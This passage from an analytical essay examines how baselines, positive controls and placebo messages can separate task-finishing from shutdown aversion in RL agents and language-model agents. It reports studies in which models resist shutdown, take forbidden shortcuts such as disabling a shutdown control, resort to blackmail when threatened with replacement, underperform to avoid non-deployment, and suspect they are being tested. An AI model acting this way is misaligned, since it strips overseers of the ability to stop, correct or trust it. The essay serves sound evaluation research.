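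Another of their maps uses a signal to avoid the problem of knowledge. A tile on the short route punishes the agent only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Both programs learned to use the short route when the supervisor was absent. The tile looked the same either way, so a reflex to the tile alone can't explain this. A reflex to the combination of tile and supervisor could, because a policy can depend on any signal that was present in training.

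More than one of these explanations can also apply to a real agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the language model gpt-oss-20b could walk to a goal on a grid it could see in full. Mirroring or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, didn't significantly affect its performance, which is evidence against a habit of moving in one direction. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key. But when the researchers removed the door and left the useless key in place, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves would have inferred a goal that the model didn't have.

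Researchers have also begun to vary one factor at a time in more realistic tests. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten language models office tasks with a forbidden shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control. Blocking the permitted way to finish raised use of the shortcut by 15.7 percentage points, which suggests that the models used it to complete the task. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied what the agent stood to lose. The agent's resistance blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when it faced deletion and 12% when it faced a restriction, a difference that the task alone doesn't obviously explain.

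#### What a price measures

Adding a penalty to a route measures how strong an agent's motive for taking it is, but it doesn't identify the motive, because both the task-seeker and the avoider switch routes if the penalty is large enough. To tell them apart, we can test each agent with and without the operator present. The task-seeker switches at the same penalty in either case, while the avoider accepts a penalty only when the operator is present.

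The amount an agent gives up to avoid interruption also has to exceed the reward it would expect to lose by being interrupted. In the off-switch gridworld, with the route lengths assumed earlier, the direct route earns 44 points without an interruption but −28 on average. An agent that only maximized its score would give up as many as 72 points to press the button, far more than the 4 that A2C gave up. If an agent still pressed it at a loss of 80 points, its behavior would be harder to explain by its score.

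### Positive controls

All these tests can also miss an agent that does avoid interruption. Experimenters can check for this with a *positive control*, an agent deliberately trained to avoid interruption, which the test should detect. For the cart, we could subtract extra points for every stop during training, then run the trained learners through the same analysis as the others.

The share of positive controls that the test catches determines how strongly a negative finding supports indifference. Suppose the test wrongly flags 5% of indifferent learners. If it catches 18 out of 20 positive controls, a learner is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 times as likely to go unflagged if it is indifferent as if it avoids interruption like the controls. If the test catches only 6 out of 20, the ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, and the negative finding provides almost no evidence. Training controls with several sizes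 of penalty also helps, because a test that detects only extreme avoidance could miss the mild avoidance we would expect from an ordinary learner.

A bad positive control can make a test look better than it is. *How to train your model organism* (2026) sets out three criteria for language models trained to show a particular behaviour. The model should show the behaviour reliably, remain about as capable as the original, and produce output that does not look obviously unnatural. The criteria are meant for studying the inner workings of models, but they also suit carts. If the penalty also made the controls worse at balancing the pole, the test might be detecting poor balancing instead of avoidance.

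#### Smart walkers

*Smart walkers in discrete space* (Peri, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on learned pursuit, includes an almost ready-made positive control. It puts two walkers, Alice and Bob, on a line of 11 cells, with Alice on the left and Bob on the right. At every turn, each moves left, moves right or stays put. They can't pass each other, and the game ends when they meet.

If both move at random, with a probability of 1/3 for each option, we can calculate the average meeting time exactly. The pair of positions is the state of a Markov chain with 121 states, and the equations are the same as for expected visits in a gridworld:

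t = (I − T)⁻¹ c

Here *t* lists the average meeting times from every pair of positions, and T holds the probabilities of moving between pairs. The vector *c* is 0 for pairs where the walkers have already met and 1 for all others. We estimate that walkers that start at opposite ends meet after about 58 moves.

The researchers then trained Alice by Q-learning for 10,000 games while Bob kept moving at random. In one version, her reward fell steadily from +1 for a meeting in the leftmost cell to −1 for a meeting in the rightmost. Another version also subtracted points for every move, and a third gave the highest reward for meeting in the middle. The researchers ran 10,000 test games with each trained policy, and the meeting places matched the formula when it used Alice's learned policy. Training substantially changed where the walkers met and how long they took to meet on average.

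The size of such a change is weak evidence of its cause. With the first reward and no penalty for delay, Alice does best by waiting in the leftmost cell. We calculate that Bob then takes 165 moves on average to reach her from the far end, nearly three times as long as two random walkers need. Alice earns her reward by meeting Bob, and she waits because the meeting place matters, but judged by the random-walk baseline she seems to be avoiding him.

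In the positive control, both walkers learn. Alice is now a predator that gains a point for catching Bob, and Bob is prey that loses one. Both discount the future, so Bob benefits from delaying capture. After training, Alice moves right and Bob retreats to the right-hand end. If she goes straight there from the left-hand end, she catches him after 10 moves. That is well below the baseline of 58, so Bob seems to be seeking her out, even though he is the only walker in the study that learned to avoid anyone.

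Peri and colleagues also propose a measure of learning for observers who don't know the reward, based on how evenly the pair spreads over its possible positions. This measure fell during training in every version, whether Alice was waiting for Bob or Bob was fleeing from her. It can therefore show that a walker has learned something, but not that it has learned to avoid.

We can see Bob's avoidance by changing only his behaviour. Against a predator that walks straight to the right, a prey that starts at the right-hand end and moves at random lasts 8.8 moves on average, by our calculation, while Bob lasts 10. A few dozen games would be enough to detect this small difference.

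## Baselines for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing commands, and a program runs them and returns the results to the model. The agent has no position or speed, so the formulas with distances and diffusion rates don't apply. The Markov-chain method still applies because it needs only a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them.

### Tool calls as states of a Markov chain

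Suppose an agent repairs software, and one of the settings files it sometimes edits also controls whether an operator can stop it. Nobody has mentioned a stop. After an ordinary command, the agent does more ordinary work 90% of the time, opens the settings 5% of the time and finishes 5% of the time. After opening the settings, it returns to work 80% of the time and edits them 20% of the time. Let *w* be the chance that the rest of a run includes an edit after an ordinary command, and *s* the same chance after the agent has opened the settings:

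w = 0.9w + 0.05s

s = 0.8w + 0.2

The solution is w = 1/6, or about 17%. If the agent also edited the settings in 17% of runs after a warning about being stopped, the edits would be no evidence that the warning affected its behavior.

This model considers only the last command, but an agent's next command depends on everything in its context. The whole context would be a proper state, but the same context rarely occurs twice. Experimenters can get around this by restoring a recorded context and sampling the agent's next command many times.

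A uniformly random agent is nearly useless as a baseline for language-model agents. If it picks from 40 commands, and an act against shutdown takes four particular commands in a row, it would produce that sequence in about one of every 26,000 runs of 100 commands. Observing the act once would therefore be enough to reject random choice, but so would observing one successful bug fix, so beating this baseline shows that an agent is competent without showing that it has a motive to avoid shutdown. Random choice is still a sensible comparison when there are few options, as in Cullen and colleagues' questions about shutdown times.

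### An agent that continues its task

A more useful baseline is an agent that continues its task as if the stop message had never arrived. We can estimate its behaviour by running the same model in the same context without the message.

That agent takes no account of the stop. A *task-finisher* (the agent with κ = 0 from the previous section) takes it into account only because a stop would leave the task incomplete. Language models also follow instructions, so a task-finisher may still stop when told to, especially if the operator makes clear that stopping matters more than the task. Only resistance that neither agent would show would be evidence of an aversion to shutdown itself.

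### A lethal zone on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) ran the test most like the cart's in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* They placed eight language models on a grid and told them to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one condition, the route crossed a poison zone, and the prompt warned that any agent stepping on it would die soon. In the control condition, the route was safe.

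GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in every control trial but in only a third of the trials with poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial, with or without poison. The researchers conclude that some models put self-preservation before the task.

Masumori and Ikegami counted every move other than north as hesitation. GPT-4o-mini averaged 11.3 such moves with poison ahead and 9.3 on the safe route, which had no poison. The safe route serves as a task-only baseline, and without it all 11.3 moves could be mistaken for fear of the poison zone.

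The poison test had no random baseline, but one would have added little. Most models moved 14 cells north in the control, and by our calculation an agent that picks among four directions at random gets that far within 20 steps about once in 200,000 attempts. The researchers compared the models with a random walk only when the models were moving freely, and found that the models made more long-distance movements.

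There is no comparison with an agent that tries only to reach the treasure. Even the models that complied in every poison trial advanced only 6.7 cells on average, compared with 13 to 14 in the control, which suggests that they died on the way. If so, such an agent would gain nothing by entering the zone. A zone that ended the attempt without killing the agent would have helped to distinguish avoiding death from trying to finish the task.

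The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably about six trials per model. With six trials, a drop from six compliant to two has a p-value of about 6%. Three models showed the same drop, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the figure for any one model is very rough.

### Shutdown during a set of maths problems

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. As Thorstad describes the study, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

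An agent that simply continued its task would have asked for the next problem and shut down every time. These rates rule out that kind of agent, but not a task-finisher. Thorstad finds the result unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction was to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

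In an earlier version of the study, an instruction with the same wording had a very different result: Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. The instruction's position may explain part of the difference. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication, notes that the study found more resistance when the instruction to comply was in the system prompt, which sets the model's general rules, than when it was in the user's message.

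#### Removing the ambiguity

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance.

| What the user's message said about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
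| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

When given the two clearest messages, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in 500 runs each. In BlueDot's replication, o4-mini resisted in 15 of 100 runs with the original instructions and in none of 100 with the clarified ones.

Gemini resisted shutdown less than 93% of the time, even though it complied only 7% of the time in the first row. Under this strict rule, a model failed to comply if it tried to save its answers before shutting down. By contrast, the grading rules in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) require an "operative move against the shutdown" and exclude offers to finish tasks or export data. Gemini also sometimes failed while trying to comply, issuing no command at all because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown,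 so the researchers also told it in their clarified message to keep asking for problems.

Full compliance is also ambiguous, because an agent that never noticed the warning would have asked for the next problem every time. In BlueDot's transcripts, o4-mini acknowledged the warning before it complied, which is evidence that it had noticed.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also ran a control in which the shutdown request arrived only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, even with the original instructions. We would expect this from an agent that resists shutdown only to finish its task. The researchers conclude that the test provides little evidence of a survival drive, though they don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

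A commenter on their post replied that obeying a clear instruction doesn't show that a model lacks reasons to resist. The model may recognise that staying on helps with its task but give the instruction more weight. The commenter expects this kind of reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubts that anyone can forbid every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers answered that a model pursuing an assigned task is less worrying than one with a goal of its own, because users can add constraints to the task.

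Both sides seem to accept that the models behaved as if they were trying to finish their tasks. They disagree mainly about how dangerous such behavior is, which a baseline can't settle. Another commenter cited an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which most models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even without an assigned goal. A model that cared only about finishing its task would have no reason to do this. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

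#### What a change of instructions changes

*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) turns this case into a general test. If clarifying the priorities removes a behaviour, ambiguity probably caused it. In the paper's example, a file told models that they would not be deployed if they scored above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below 50% in about 60% of runs. Two attempts to clarify what the user wanted cut this to 6.5% and 4.2%.

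However, these changes did more than clarify. One added a note telling models to ignore the section about consequences, and the other moved that section to the end of the file, marked as removed. R1 may have scored higher because it paid less attention to the threat. *Why did my model do that?* asks how an experimenter can tell what any prompt change "actually changes". As with the cart, a matched control should differ in only one respect.

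### Stop requests in recorded work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of software work, cut each one at a random point, inserted a stop request and recorded what the model did next. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The design had 63,000 tests, combining 50 tasks or sessions from each source with seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions for it. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

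An agent that always continued its task would pass every maths test but fail all of these tests. The actual non-compliance rates were 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

In most of the few failures on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, the model just issued its next task command, as an agent that continues its task would. Such an agent would never explicitly postpone or refuse an interruption. Explicit postponements and refusals made up 17% of the failures on SWE-bench, 29% on Terminal-Bench and 70.5% on SWE-chat, or about 0.1%, 1.1% and 1.0% of all responses. In roughly a quarter of those on SWE-chat, the model accepted the request in words and asked for no delay, so it may have picked the wrong command by mistake.

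A separate model sorted the failures by the reason that the agent gave.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Accepts the request but postpones | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
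| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

This table shows no survival motive, but that is weak evidence that the agents had no such motive, because the sorting scheme had no category for it. An agent that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have been sorted under "other", or under "none" if it did not state its reason.

The wording of the requests gives better evidence of whether an agent continues in order to finish its task or to avoid shutdown. One request said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. This would leave an agent focused on finishing the task with little reason to continue, but would not change the incentive for an agent averse to shutdown. Non-compliance was lowest for this wording in all three sources, at 0.5%, 1.1% and 0.3%, compared with 1.0%, 6.4% and 1.2% for the wording about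 a scheduled shutdown. The wordings also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the task-finishing explanation but does not prove it.

#### Requests without a signature

The researchers had earlier run the two benchmarks without a signature check. They report higher non-compliance without it for every model on at least one benchmark, but they scored the two sets of runs differently. The runs without the check counted every reply that didn't stop as a failure, whereas the runs with it counted a reply as "no decision" if it neither stopped nor did any work. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

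| Model | With check: failures | With check: no decision | Without check: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 14.4% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 2.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Adding the first two columns makes the comparison fairer. Qwen's increase shrinks from fourfold to less than twofold, while Kimi's remains large. DeepSeek, which seemed to change little, fails far less often without the check.

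Refusing an unsigned request can also be the right decision. Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. Gemini stopped for 26 of them, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. A suspicious model will have a higher rate of non-compliance than one that stops for anyone, regardless of how either would respond to a request it trusted.

Language models may also recognise that they are being tested, which a cart can't do. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's non-compliant runs, Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle in 33% of runs without a warning and 89% of runs with one. Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for a reference set of real use, while both benchmarks averaged about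 0.95 or more.

### Non-compliance by stage of the task

Because Biyani and colleagues placed the requests at random, they could estimate non-compliance at each stage of the work. A live test would have survivor bias. Suppose 10% of agents always ignore stop requests and the rest always obey, and an operator sends one request at the start and another halfway through. Measured non-compliance would be 10% at the start and 100% halfway, because only the agents that ignored the first request would still be running. Inserting one request into each copy of a recording gives a measured rate of 10% at both points.

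An agent that is indifferent to shutdown can produce several curves:

- If it overlooks or misreads a fixed share of requests, the curve is flat.
- If it wants to finish and ignores a stop only when little work remains, the curve rises towards the end.
- If it distrusts unexpected messages early on but less so later, the curve falls.

A constant aversion to shutdown would also give a flat curve, so a flat curve isn't evidence against aversion. A rising curve isn't evidence of aversion either, but the shape can still help to identify a reason for non-compliance.

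On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called fewer requests suspicious. The average rate on SWE-chat stayed between 1.2% and 1.5% because a fall in Qwen's rate offset rises in Kimi's and DeepSeek's.

The rise on SWE-bench was 0.88 percentage points. Biyani and colleagues link 0.24 points of it to agents that said they were nearly finished. Most of it, 0.72 points, came from agents that carried on working without giving a reason, and a drop in suspicion offset some of the total. If the agents that gave no reason were trying to finish the task, the rise should be smaller when the task has been cancelled. It was smaller, with the rate going from 0% to 0.8% for cancelled tasks and from 0.2% to 2.7% for scheduled shutdowns. But the final-tenth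 rates of 0.8% and 2.7% represent only about three and seven responses.

### Independent observations and placebo messages

The 63,000 tests are not independent observations, for the same reason that a million cart positions are not. Biyani and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks. For DeepSeek on SWE-bench, the rate is 3.6%, with an interval from 1.5% to 6.2%. Treating its 3,000 responses as independent would narrow the interval to about 2.9% to 4.3%. About 240 independent responses would give an interval as wide as the one from resampling.

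The right unit also depends on the claim. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's 1,000 compliant runs show with 95% confidence that Gemini's non-compliance rate is below 0.3%, but only for that model, message and test. A claim about language models in general requires testing many models and wordings. When Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models the plainest stop request on SWE-bench without a signature check, non-compliance ranged from 0% to 78%. A claim that a training method causes resistance requires testing several models trained independently with that method, just as Möhn's experiment needed many training runs.

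A matched control for these tests could use a placebo message that interrupts the work just as abruptly but doesn't stop the agent. For example, the operator could tell the agent to drop its current task and start another, using the same signature and at the same point in the recording. An agent that resists shutdown because it is trying to finish its task should resist this message about as often. If Qwen ignored 11% of such messages on Terminal-Bench, its 11.7% rate for stop requests would not be evidence of an aversion to shutdown. If it ignored only 1%, trying to finish the task would not be enough to explain the difference.
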